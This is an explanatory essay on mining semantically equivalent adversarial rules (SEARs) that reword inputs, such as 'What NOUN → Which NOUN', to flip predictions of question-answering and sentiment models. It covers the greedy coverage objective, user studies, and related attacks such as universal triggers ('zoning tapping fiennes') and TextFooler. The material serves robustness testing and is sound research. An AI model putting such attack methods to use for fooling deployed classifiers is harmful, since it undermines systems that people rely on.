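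The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so at least 90% of the sentences that the rule rewrites must count as equivalent to their originals. The average must include only sentences that contain the antecedent. If it included the whole dataset, every sentence that the rule left alone would count as a perfect match, and a rare rule could pass even if it changed the meaning of every sentence it rewrote.

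To apply the filter, the program has to score sentences that the translators did not propose. It can do this because a decoder can assign a probability to any sentence, including one that its own beam search would never have found. The program repeats this scoring for every candidate rule and every sentence the rule matches, so the amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the dataset.

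*Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) also describes tagged replacement rules for fooling text classifiers. Its list of successful rules includes "small [Noun] → tiny [Noun]", which keeps the meaning of most sentences, but also "first [Noun] → second [Noun]", which the filter would catch. Applied to a review that says "The first film was better", that rule reverses which of the two films is judged better, so a changed prediction would not be a bug.

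The 90% requirement still lets bad rules through. A rule that rewrites 200 questions can change the meaning of 20 of them and pass. The filter also judges each sentence by the translation score, whose threshold is very low, so a rule can score 100% and still seem wrong to a reader. And the filter is unreliable for rules with few matches. For example, a rule might keep the meaning in 70% of all sentences but match only five in the dataset. It passes only if all five keep their meaning, which has probability $0.7^5$, or about one in six. Among thousands of narrow candidates, many bad ones will pass by luck. The other two requirements keep most of these off the final list, since a rule with five matches can produce at most five adversaries.

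### The coverage objective

Ribeiro and colleagues combine the demands for many adversaries and for little repetition into one quantity. Let $X$ be the correctly answered inputs and $B$ the number of rules that a person is willing to read. Among all sets $R$ of at most $B$ rules that passed the filter, the program looks for the one with the largest

$$F(R)=\sum_{x\in X}\ \max_{r\in R}\ S(x,r(x))\,\mathrm{SEA}(x,r(x)).$$

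The product inside is the weight of rule $r$ on input $x$. It is zero if the rule doesn't fool the model on $x$, and otherwise equals the semantic score of the rewording. Each input counts only once, at the highest weight any rule in the set has on it. If every score were 1, $F(R)$ would be the number of inputs on which at least one rule fools the model, and dividing it by the size of $X$ would give the flip rate of the set.

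In practice the scores can be far below 1, which strongly affects which rules are selected. A rule that flips 100 answers with a score of 0.005 each contributes 0.5, less than a rule that flips a single answer with a score of 0.9. Both scores are well above the filter's threshold of 0.0008, so the objective is much stricter than the filter about closeness in meaning. But it also favors small edits and common words, as the translators do, and a developer who cares most about the number of failures might prefer the rule that flips 100 answers.

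Counting each input once also determines which of the dozen or more variants from one adversary is chosen. On "What color is it?", the rules "What color → Which color" and "What NOUN → Which NOUN" produce the same sentence and so have the same weight. Once the NOUN version is in the set, the narrower one adds nothing. The objective thus favours the broadest rule available, and only the filter prevents it from favouring "What → Which" over both.

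### Choosing the rules greedily

There are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 rules from 1,000 candidates, which is too many to try. The problem is also NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a greedy method that starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ the most.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this works. It has three rules and five inputs, and the person will read two of the rules. A dash means the rule does not fool the model on that input.

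| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | – | 2.4 |
| $r_2$ | 1.0 | 0.9 | – | – | – | 1.9 |
| $r_3$ | – | – | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The greedy method first picks $r_1$, which has the highest total. It then calculates how much each remaining rule would add. $r_2$ would raise the best weight from 0.9 to 1.0 on $x_1$ and from 0.8 to 0.9 on $x_2$, a total gain of 0.2. $r_3$ covers only inputs that $r_1$ doesn't, so it would add its full 1.1. The method therefore picks $r_3$, for a final value of 3.5. Ranking the rules by their separate totals would have selected $r_1$ and $r_2$, for a value of 2.6.

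If the person then rejects $r_1$ because it changes the meaning, $r_2$ is no longer redundant, and its gain goes from 0.2 back to 1.9. In their user study, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recomputed the remaining selection each time someone rejected a rule.

The shrinking gain of $r_2$ is an instance of submodularity, the mathematical name for diminishing returns. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with friendship: a new friend is worth more to someone who has none than to someone who already has several. Here, a rule adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. To see that this always holds for $F$, write $w_r(x)$ for the weight of rule $r$ on input $x$ and $m_R(x)$ for the highest weight that any rule in $R$ already has there. Adding $r$ to $R$ raises $F$ by

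$$F(R\cup\{r\})-F(R)=\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;w_r(x)-m_R(x)\big).$$

Adding rules to $R$ never lowers $m_R(x)$, so no term of this sum can grow. No term is negative, so adding a rule never lowers $F$, a property called monotonicity.

These two properties give the greedy method a guarantee. Take the best possible set of $B$ rules, and call the difference between its value and the value reached so far the gap. Adding all $B$ of those rules to the current set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close a $1/B$ share of it by itself. The greedy method picks the rule with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1-1/B$ of the gap, and after $B$ steps

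$$F(R_{\text{greedy}})\;\geq\;\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{B}\big)^{B}\Big)\,F(R_{\text{best}})\;\geq\;\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\Big)\,F(R_{\text{best}}),$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $1-1/e$ is about 0.63. In plain words, the greedy set is worth at least 63% of the best possible one, and the bound is 75% for two rules and about 64% for twenty. The result goes back to Nemhauser and others in 1978, and *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) still counts it among the best known in the field. In a blog post of 2015, *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, Ribeiro proves it and describes a way to save time. Since gains can only shrink, a rule's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its present gain, and the program can skip any rule whose old gain is already too small to win.

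The greedy choice is the best one in the toy example, but it isn't always. Suppose rule A covers $x_1$ and $x_2$ with 1.0 each, and B covers $x_3$ and $x_4$ with 1.0 each. Rule C covers $x_1$ and $x_3$ with 1.0 each and $x_5$ with 0.1. These weights are also invented. The greedy method starts with C, worth 2.1, and then adding either A or B contributes only 1.0 more, for a total of 3.1. A and B together are worth 4.0, so the greedy set reaches 77.5% of the optimum, close to the 75% floor.

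The guarantee covers only the value of $F$ over the candidates the program has. It does not ensure that the rules keep the meaning or that the translators proposed the rewordings that matter most. $F$ also scores each rule separately. Bilmes notes that some things, such as coffee and milk, are worth more together than apart, and the same could be true of two rewordings. A model might answer correctly after "What → Which" and after "color → colour", but fail on "Which colour". $F$ does not count that failure. An objective that counted it would no longer have diminishing returns, and the guarantee would weaken. For functions that are only approximately submodular, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* gives the bound $1-e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how nearly diminishing returns hold. This bound equals the old one at $\gamma=1$ and falls to 39% at $\gamma=0.5$.

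### How a rule differs from its relatives

A single adversary shows that the model fails on "Which color is the tray?" with a particular photograph, but a developer can't tell from it whether the cause is the word "Which", the tray or the picture. A rule is a general claim that the developer can test on sentences the program was never given. Madsen and colleagues therefore class the adversary as a local explanation of a model and the rule as a global one. They add that a neural network probably can't be reduced to a simple set of rules, so such methods explain only one aspect of it. These rules explain where the model fails, but only partly, because they give no condition that separates the sentences it gets wrong from those it gets right.

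Rules also resemble the entries of a paraphrase dictionary. The largest early one, *PPDB* (Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, 2013), applied Bannard and Callison-Burch's pivot method to more than 100 million sentence pairs. Its English part has over 220 million entries, such as those pairing "thrown into jail" with "arrested", "imprisoned" and "locked up". About 140 million of them are patterns with grammatical labels in place of some words. PPDB scores the quality of each paraphrase without reference to any model, whereas a SEAR depends on the model under test. "What NOUN → Which NOUN" made the list for the photograph model because it caused errors there, but it would be useless for debugging a model that handles "Which" well. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) falls between these two approaches. It took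 the idea of rules from the 2018 paper and derived word replacements meant to fool many models at once.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes another kind of general attack, the universal trigger, which it defines as a string of words or characters that makes a model give a chosen prediction when attached to any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting a string containing "new york" before the paragraph being asked about made the question-answering model BiDAF answer exactly "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions.

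Their search looks for the string $t_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises the model's average error with respect to the chosen prediction $\tilde y$:

$$\arg\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\,f(t_{\text{adv}};t))\big],$$

where $t$ is an input, the semicolon joins the two texts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. It starts from a filler such as "the the the" and uses the model's gradients to swap in more harmful words, so it needs white-box access. Nothing in the formula asks whether the result is good English or means the same as before. Wallace and colleagues themselves point to two differences from SEARs. Triggers work on any input, whereas a rule works only where its antecedent occurs, and triggers are specific to a model, whereas the paraphrases behind SEARs are "model-agnostic". The second point is true of the translators, which have no information about $f$. But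 the program chooses among their paraphrases by testing them on $f$, so the final list of rules does depend on the model.

The missing condition on meaning becomes a problem when triggers consist of ordinary words. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make triggers more natural by restricting the sequence of word classes and favouring strings to which a language model assigns high probability. Their triggers cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. One trigger is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with those words and then praises the film is no longer plainly positive, so a model that labels it negative has not clearly made a mistake. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words of praise and blame from their sentiment triggers for this reason. Under the definition of an SEA, the altered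 review ought to fail $\mathrm{SemEq}$ regardless of the model's prediction.

### What the rules cannot express

A rule changes one short stretch of text, so it cannot make a second change elsewhere in the sentence to keep the grammar right. For example, replacing "Everyone" with "All the people" in "Everyone in the photo is smiling" also requires changing "is" to "are". A rule that covered both changes would have to include the words between them, "in the photo", and would then fit almost no other sentence.

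For the same reason, some good adversaries lead to useless rules. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their program reworded "Today the graphics are crap" as "Today, graphics are bullshit". The new version replaces "the" with a comma and changes the last word. The shortest single stretch that covers both edits is "the graphics are crap", nearly the whole sentence. One of the edits may have been enough to fool the model, but the derivation does not try them separately.

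The rules cannot move a clause. To turn "Although the plot is thin, I enjoyed it" into "I enjoyed it, although the plot is thin", a rule would have to replace the entire sentence. Tags help little, since each one stands for exactly one word, and the pattern would fit only sentences with the same classes of words in the same order. Some of the patterns Ganitkevitch and colleagues collected are more flexible because their labels can stand for a phrase of any length. One turns "the working conditions of teachers" into "the teachers' working conditions", whatever the length of the phrase before "of". SEARs cannot move phrases this way, although an example invented by Madsen and colleagues suggests that they can. In it, the rule "DET year's → this year" turns "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" into "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year". Taken literally, that rule gives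 "this year best and most unpredictable comedy", because it cannot move the phrase to the end.

Other programs can reorder the parts of a sentence. OpenAttack, a software library of attacks on text models, includes a 2018 paraphraser by Iyyer and others that takes a sentence and a grammatical template. One template puts a subordinate clause first, followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate, which would move the "although" clause to the front. The paraphraser finds adversaries one sentence at a time, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that its inventors did not try to derive rules from them.

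## What the rules revealed, and how they compare with what people find

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their search on all three systems and published fifteen of the rules as examples of bugs. Each rule has a flip rate, the share of all correctly predicted inputs that the system gets wrong after the rule rewrites them. In these rules, VERB stands for any verb, VBD for a past-tense verb, ADV for adverbs, including "where" and "how", and DET for words such as "the" and "a".

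| System | Rule | Flip rate | A rewritten input | Answer before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (paragraphs) | ? → ?? | 3% | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km / more than 1,050,000 |
| | What VBZ → What's | 2% | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions / Teachers in Wales |
| | What VERB → So what VERB | 2% | So what was Ghandi's work called? | Satyagraha / Civil Disobedience |
| | What VBD → And what VBD | 2% | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor / laboratory |
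| | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal / wool |
| | WP is → WP's | 1% | What's the oncorhynchus also called? | chum salmon / keta |
| Visual7W model (photographs) | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood / Marble |
| | WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | Who's holding the baby? | Woman / Man |
| | color → colour | 2.2% | What colour is the jet? | Gray / Blue |
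| | ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% | Where's the jet? | Sky / Airport |
| fastText (film reviews) | is → was | 4% | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive / negative |
| | movie → film | 2% | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative / positive |
| | film → movie | 1% | Excellent movie. | positive / negative |
| | this → that | 1% | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | negative / positive |
| | DET NOUN is → It is | 1% | It is terrible. | negative / positive |

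The two question-answering models have different designs and were trained on different data, yet both fail when a question is reworded to use a contraction or "Which". BiDAF also fails when "So" or "And" is added to the start of a question, which suggested to Ribeiro and colleagues that it handles a conversational style poorly. They found the sentiment rules surprising, because the swapped words express no opinion and the sentences around them contain clear opinion words such as "excellent" and "sucked".

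The mistakes vary a good deal in seriousness, but the flip rate counts each as one error. BiDAF gives the population of Cologne, a figure from the same paragraph, as the length of the Rhine. The wrong answer "Keta" is at least part of the Latin name of the chum salmon.

For two of the BiDAF rules, Ribeiro and colleagues give the number of flips: 70 for "WP is → WP's" and 202 for the doubled question mark. The percentages can be checked against these counts. SQuAD has just over 100,000 questions, about a tenth of them in the development set. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), who presented the error-analysis tool *Errudite*, found that the same implementation of BiDAF gave exactly the right answer 68% of the time. That makes roughly 7,000 correct answers, of which 70 is 1% and 202 is just under 3%.

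Contracting "is" cannot account for all the flips caused by "What VBZ → What's". That rule flips about 2% of correct answers, or at least 105 after allowing for rounding. "WP is → WP's" flips only 70, even though it covers "Who is" as well as "What is", so at least 35 of the first rule's flips must come from other verbs. Some will be cases of "What has", as in the question about publicity and teacher misconduct. Others may come from "What does" or "What causes", where the contraction is colloquial at best and sometimes nonsense.

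The four photograph rules together flip more than 10% of the predictions, which Ribeiro and colleagues call "of critical concern" for a model headed for production. The rules' separate rates add to 11.5%, so the rules overlap by less than 1.5 percentage points. Most of the overlap must be in questions that begin "What color", since two of the rules apply there.

### What a flip rate hides

A low flip rate can mean that a rule seldom does harm or that it seldom applies. If $X$ is the set of correctly predicted inputs and $X_r$ the part of it that rule $r$ matches, then

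$$\text{flip rate}(r)=\frac{|X_r|}{|X|}\times\frac{\text{number of flips}}{|X_r|}.$$

A rule's flip rate is the share of inputs it matches multiplied by the share of those it breaks. Suppose a model gets 1,000 inputs right and a rule matches 40 of them, or 4%. If it breaks half of the 40, it flips 20 answers and has a flip rate of 2%. Another rule might match all 1,000 inputs and also break 20. Its flip rate is also 2%, but people who use the first rule's wording lose half of the right answers, compared with one in fifty for the second.

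The doubled question mark is like the second rule in this example. Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so the rule's 3% flip rate is close to the true share of matched answers that it breaks. "Color → colour" is more like the first rule. The Stanford reading group whose discussion Nie wrote up objected that if only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", a flip rate of 2.2% would mean that the British spelling made the model answer wrongly every time.

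On colour questions, the new spelling turns roughly one right answer in five into a wrong one, which is much worse than 2.2% suggests but far from the 100% that the reading group thought possible. This estimate relies on *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016), which found that about 5,000 of the 42,031 questions in the Visual7W test set, or 12%, concern colours. If the correctly answered validation questions have the same make-up, the new spelling changes 2.2 of every 12 right answers on colour questions, about 18%. The share would be somewhat higher if the model is worse at colours than at other things. Jabri and colleagues' models were, and the best of them scored about 57% on colours and shapes against 67.1% overall. If this model is worse at colours by the same proportion, the estimate rises to 22%.

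The same count gives an upper bound on the harm done by "Which". Nearly all the colour questions presumably begin "What color", so "What NOUN → Which NOUN" matches at least those, and also questions about animals, sports and kinds of floor. With a flip rate of 3.9%, the rule can change no more than about 39% of the right answers on the questions it matches, even on the less favourable assumption about colours. The model therefore kept most of its right answers on these questions, although it had never seen one that began with "Which".

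In their survey of methods for explaining language models, Madsen and colleagues describe the flip rate as a rule's "success-rate" at producing adversaries. That is accurate only for a rule that matches every input. For the "colour" rule, the flip rate is probably about a tenth of the success rate.

Flip rates also leave out wrong answers that a rewording corrects. The photograph model got 55.6% of the validation questions right, and the rule "What NOUN → Which NOUN" flipped 3.9% of those right answers, or 2.2% of all questions. Accuracy therefore fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. It probably fell by less, because some wrong answers will also have changed, and with only four options, a few of them will have become right.

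Other researchers have used different denominators. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, a 2019 paper on programs that check claims against Wikipedia, applied 65 hand-written rules and gave its main results only for the 2,708 claims that the rules matched. On those claims, one system's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 39.2%. Similarly, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used CheckList, a method for testing language models on one ability at a time, and divided the failures by the number of test cases for that ability. One commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the cases in which only a place name had changed.

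Such a rate measures how badly the model handles a wording, but not how often users will write it. CheckList includes tests that some models failed every time, on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and the priority of that bug depends on how common such sentences are. Errudite displays both the error rate and the frequency. In one of its examples, questions that begin with "how many" and an adjective make up 0.6% of a dataset of questions about images, and the model gets 62.9% of them wrong. Multiplying these figures, as a flip rate does, would give 0.4%, and a developer would probably ignore the problem.

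### Crowdworkers and the program on single sentences

Automated search is only worthwhile if people can't easily find the same failures themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this first for individual adversaries. For each of two tasks, answering questions about photographs and classifying film reviews, they randomly drew 100 correctly predicted inputs and showed each one to three crowdworkers. Each worker had ten attempts to reword the input so that the prediction changed but the meaning did not. Workers saw immediately whether each attempt had worked, then chose the successful one closest to the original. The researchers compared these with the program's adversary that had the highest semantic score for the same input. In a third condition, workers chose the adversary closest in meaning to the original from the program's top five.

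Other crowdworkers then judged the results. At least ten of them rated each adversary from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and it counted as valid if the median rating was 4 or more. Three workers on each of 100 inputs gave 300 comparisons per task:

| Who found a valid adversary | Photograph questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People writing their own | 101 (34%) | 76 (25%) |
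| The program's top choice | 108 (36%) | 78 (26%) |
| People choosing from the program's top five | 135 (45%) | 99 (33%) |

The first two rows are a tie. Nie reports that the program "narrowly beats" people on the photographs, but the program alone succeeded in 18% of comparisons and people alone in 16%, a gap of seven comparisons. Because the program made just one proposal per input, its 108 successes are 36 questions counted three times, which is too few to establish so small a difference.

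The gain from letting people choose is larger and appears in both tasks. It means the program often had a valid adversary among its first five but ranked a faulty one above it. Choosing is also easier than writing. Ribeiro and colleagues use the third row to compare their method with a variant of HotFlip that replaces whole words and tries to keep the meaning. On sentiment, they report about 1.6% for HotFlip and about 33% for their own adversaries, or 26% without human help.

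People and the program mostly succeeded on different inputs. On the photographs, both found a valid adversary in only 54 comparisons, while at least one did in 155 (52%). On the reviews, the figures were 31 and 123. People also changed far more of each sentence than the program did. They overlooked tiny changes, such as "males" for "men" in "Where are the men?" or "They're" for "They are" at the start of a review. The program missed freer rewordings, such as "did not deliver what I hoped" for "was a huge disappointment", and ones that depend on the picture. For example, one worker turned "How many suitcases?" into "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which no translator could propose from the text alone.

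Ten attempts is few compared with a program that can query the model as often as needed. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, gave people more attempts. Their 43 crowdworkers made at least 15 rounds of changes to each film review. They saw the model's output after every round, and colours marked the words that most affected it. They could replace words but not add or delete any. They were trying to fool RoBERTa, a much stronger model than fastText, with 93.8% accuracy on such reviews.

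The crowdworkers changed the model's prediction on 48.8% of the reviews. Independent raters found that the sentiment had survived in only 58% of those cases, so the workers produced valid adversaries for about 28% of all reviews, close to the 25% found in 2018. Researchers with experience in language processing changed fewer predictions than the crowdworkers did. The best algorithm in the comparison, TextFooler, changed 99.4%, and the sentiment survived in 93% of those cases. By then an automatic search could produce more valid adversaries than people could, although sentiment can survive a change that alters much of the rest of the meaning. People needed an average of only 10.9 queries to the model per success, while some of the algorithms needed thousands.

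The first study would have meant little without the ratings, because a raw count of successes can be very misleading. *AtomEval* (2026) shows this with factual claims that the language model GPT-4.1 rewrote to fool a program that verifies them. Rewrites that left out details changed the verdict on 41.07% of claims, but only 2.13% changed the verdict while keeping the factual content intact. A filter for surface similarity hardly helped, since it let through 40.27%.

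### Trained subjects and whole rules

For the second study, which was about rules, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They call these people experts, but Nie replies that, strictly speaking, the experts should have been linguistics students.

*Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) shows the screens the subjects used. On one, they could ask the model their own questions about the validation photographs and compare the new answers with the old. On another, they typed a search-and-replace rule and saw how many mistakes it caused, with a list of the affected sentences and their part-of-speech tags. They had to cause as many mistakes as possible in the validation data using only rules that preserved meaning, and submit their best set of at most ten rules. The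 researchers told them they could finish each task in about 15 minutes.

Afterwards each subject went through 20 mined rules per task, one at a time, and accepted those that kept the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues counted no more than the first ten acceptances, so that neither side had more than ten rules. They then compared each subject's own rules with the mined rules that the same subject had accepted:

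| | Photograph questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, subjects' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flip rate, accepted mined rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flip rate, both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes to write rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes to judge mined rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

On the photographs, the mined rules caused 4.7 times as many mistakes as the rules people found (14.2 / 3.0). On the reviews, they caused 3.3 times as many (10.9 / 3.3). The abstract of the 2018 paper gives "four times as many", which is the average of the two ratios, and its introduction gives "3 to 4 times", which is too low for the photographs.

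Although the subjects' rules caused fewer failures than the mined ones, adding them to the mined set raised the flip rate by 1.5 points on the photographs and 1.6 on the reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this improvement as small, but it is not small relative to what the subjects found, because the mined rules had not flipped about half of the inputs that the subjects' rules did.

On both tasks, subjects exposed almost eight times as many mistakes per minute by judging mined rules as by writing rules. This comparison leaves out computing time, which can be considerable. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues mined SEARs against a program that checks claims. Mining took about a day with a sample of 1,000 claims and more than two months with all 9,999, because the number of model queries grows with the square of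 the number of inputs.

Several features of the design favour the mined rules. The most obvious is the 15-minute guideline, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to keep the sessions to a reasonable length. The subjects were new to the model, the data and the interface, whereas a developer who works on a model for months would know it better. They also had to think of a harmless rewording and find a weak spot in the model at the same time. A tag lets one rule cover many sentences, but only half of the subjects tried tags in their photograph rules, and 36% did for the reviews. The subjects always wrote rules before they judged any, so they had some practice before starting the quicker task of judging.

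The program's other advantage is that it mined and selected its rules on the same validation inputs used to compute the final flip rates. When a search tries thousands of candidate rules and keeps those with the most flips, some of them score well partly by luck and would do worse on new sentences. The subjects could also fit their rules to the data, since they had access to it and saw a running count of mistakes, but they could try only a handful of rules. A fairer test would have chosen the rules on one half of the data and counted flips on the other.

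Chance can't explain much of the result for the photographs. Jabri and colleagues report 28,020 questions in that validation set, so a model with 55.6% accuracy answers about 15,600 correctly, and a rule with a 3.9% flip rate changes about 600 of those answers. Kotzias's review collection has only 1,000 sentences from IMDB. Even if Ribeiro and colleagues used all of them, the model got only about 780 right, and a rule with a 1% flip rate would change about eight of those predictions. The ratio of 3.3 for the reviews is therefore less certain than the 4.7 for the photographs.

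All 26 subjects judged rules from a single search per task, so the spread between their results reflects how they differed over which rules to accept, and is little evidence of how another run of the search would have turned out. On the photographs, they accepted an average of fewer than nine of the 20 rules. The comparison is therefore between people working alone and people choosing from the program's suggestions.

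Later tools have also made people more productive, in different ways. CheckList gives practitioners a list of abilities to test and templates for writing many cases at once. In one study, those who used it found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) reports that CheckList users found 0.2 to 0.5 failures a minute in earlier studies, and that users of its successor, AdaTest, found 0.6 to 2. Subjects in the 2018 study accepted a little under one photograph rule a minute, which is not quite the same measure, since a single rule can stand for hundreds of failures.

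People with more time and a good knowledge of the data can do better than the subjects did. Thorne and colleagues wrote 61 rules by hand after studying the most common sentence patterns in a set of factual claims. One rule turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". They compared their rules with SEARs on six systems using raw potency, the average amount by which the systems fall short of a perfect score. Raw potency was 63.2% for the hand-written rules, 57.8% for the best set of SEARs and 44.8% for unaltered claims. The hand-written rules also produced faulty sentences less often.

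This comparison, in turn, favours the hand-written rules. Of the 61 rules, 42 negate the claim and reverse its label, so they test whether a system detects a change of meaning, which SEARs by definition do not test. Only the other 19 can be compared directly with the mined rules, and they reduced accuracy less than the negations did for all but one of the systems.

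## Whether the rules keep the meaning

Ribeiro and colleagues call a changed answer a bug because they assume that the rule keeps the meaning of the input and that a correct model's answer depends only on that meaning. If both assumptions hold, a model that answers the original correctly and the rewording differently has made a mistake. But a search-and-replace rule operates on words and tags, so the assumption that it keeps the meaning needs separate evidence.

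Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, also require attacks on machine translation to preserve the input's meaning. Without this requirement, they point out, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial". They treat the preservation of meaning as a matter of degree. If $s$ is the similarity between the original and the altered input, from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the fraction by which the translation's score drops, an attack succeeds when $s+d>1$, that is, when it destroys more of the output's meaning than of the input's. This test doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because a flipped label gives $d=1$, so any similarity above zero would be enough. Michel and colleagues say that the threshold has to be adapted for classification, which means that someone must decide how much of the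 meaning has to survive.

### Three senses of "equivalent"

Two sentences are strictly synonymous if they mean the same thing in every context. They are equivalent for a task if the correct answer is the same for both. They are equivalent by judgement if people who compare them say so. Nie notes that sentences can have the same effect in a particular task without being synonymous.

The argument needs only equivalence for the task. Write $y^*(x)$ for the correct answer to $x$, and suppose that $y^*(r(x))=y^*(x)$. If the model is right about $x$ and changes its answer on $r(x)$, then

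$$f(r(x))\neq f(x)=y^*(x)=y^*(r(x)),$$

so it is wrong about $r(x)$. Strict synonymy would guarantee the last equality in almost any task, but it is more than the argument requires. People's judgements are evidence for the equality and can be mistaken.

Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers rate each adversary from 1 to 5. An adversary passed with a median of at least 4, one step below "exactly the same meaning", so four of ten raters could have chosen "completely unrelated" and it would still have passed. For questions about photographs, the workers also saw the picture, which brings their judgement closer to equivalence for the task. They could see, for instance, whether "it" in "What color is it?" could only mean the tray. The scale has no separate grade for bad grammar, whereas the second-highest grade on Michel and colleagues' six-level scale is for sentences whose meaning is essentially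 equal but which contain some unnatural expressions.

The effect of choosing one sense of "equivalent" over another is clearest in the published sentiment rules. At least 20 of the 26 trained subjects accepted each rule, so all of them count as equivalent by judgement.

"Is → was" changes the time a sentence refers to, so it doesn't strictly preserve meaning. "The show was good" can even suggest that the show has since got worse. This hardly matters for sentiment, because praise in the past tense is still praise, and a model that labels "Ray Charles was legendary" negative has made a mistake. For factual claims, whether the change matters depends on the claim. FEVER is a collection of short claims that people checked against Wikipedia, and *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022) includes the instructions they followed. They were to ignore differences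 of tense that don't affect the meaning, so "Frank Sinatra is a musician" counts as supported by a sentence saying that he was a singer. But a claim that puts Neil Armstrong's career as an astronaut in 2013 counts as refuted, because he was no longer alive that year.

The rule "this → that" turns "The camera really likes her in this movie" into "The camera really likes her in that movie". In a review, "this movie" is the one under review, and "that movie" may be another. The sentence is favourable either way, but a system that collected opinions about a particular film would have more reason to treat the two versions differently.

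"Movie → film" comes closest to strict synonymy, but one of the two examples Ribeiro and colleagues give for it slightly changes the meaning. The rule turns "This is not movie making" into "This is not film making", and "film making" suggests a craft more strongly. Both sentences are dismissive, though, so the model is wrong to change its prediction from negative to positive. The reverse rule, "film → movie", has clearer exceptions, since it would turn "a thin film of dust" into "a thin movie of dust".

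The rule "DET NOUN is → It is" most clearly fails to preserve strict synonymy. "The dialog is atrocious" is about the dialogue, while "It is atrocious" seems to be about the whole film. Both labels are negative, and the rule is sound for short sentences like this one. It would do worse on "The ending is a disaster, but the film is wonderful", which it would turn into a contradiction. It would fail more often in FEVER, because FEVER's instructions require every claim to name its subject.

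Ribeiro and colleagues' phrase "semantically equivalent" is therefore about right for most of these rules if it means that the sentiment stays the same, but too strong if it means synonymy. In the weaker sense, approval for one task doesn't carry over to another, and a rule can qualify even if it plainly changes what a claim says. For example, the FEVER instructions state that someone who won five Academy Awards also won three, so a rule "five → three" would leave the verdict on a supported claim about awards unchanged.

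### What people accepted and rejected

The trained subjects judged 20 mined rules for each task. On average they accepted 17.32 of the 20 for sentiment but only 8.69 for questions about photographs. All of these rules had passed the automatic 90% filter based on the translation score, yet people rejected more than half of those for photographs.

The subjects also agreed less about the photograph rules. Only 4 of these rules were accepted by 20 or more subjects, compared with 16 for sentiment. The average subject accepted 8.69 photograph rules, and at most 4 of those could be the widely accepted ones, so at least 4.69 were rules that fewer than 20 subjects accepted. The procedure may explain part of this, because the list changed after each rejection. Different people therefore saw different rules, and a rule seen by fewer than 20 people couldn't get 20 acceptances.

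Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sentiment rules contain fewer part-of-speech tags and are easier to judge. The tasks themselves may also matter, because changing a preposition can change the answer to a question, while an edit rarely changes sentiment if it leaves the words of praise or blame alone. Subjects were asked to judge meaning, not the answer, so this difference would explain the gap only if they had the task in mind as they judged.

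Ribeiro and colleagues show three of the rejected photograph rules. The tag VBP marks present-tense verbs that are not third-person singular, such as "are" and "do".

| Rejected rule | Rewritten question | Answer before / after |
|---|---|---|
| on → in | What is in the background? | A building / Mountains |
| | What is in? | Lights / The television |
| VBP → is | Where is the water bottles? | Table / Vending machine |
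| | Where is the people gathered? | Living room / Kitchen |
| VERB on → VERB | What is the background? | A building / Mountains |
| | What are the planes parked? | Concrete / Landing strip |

They blame the semantic score, which favours common terms and doesn't penalise changes of preposition enough. That fits "on → in", although the rule's first example is a good one. The original question was "What is on the background?", and its writer probably meant "in". In the second example, the rule changes "What is on?", which means "What is switched on?", to "What is in?", which has no definite meaning.

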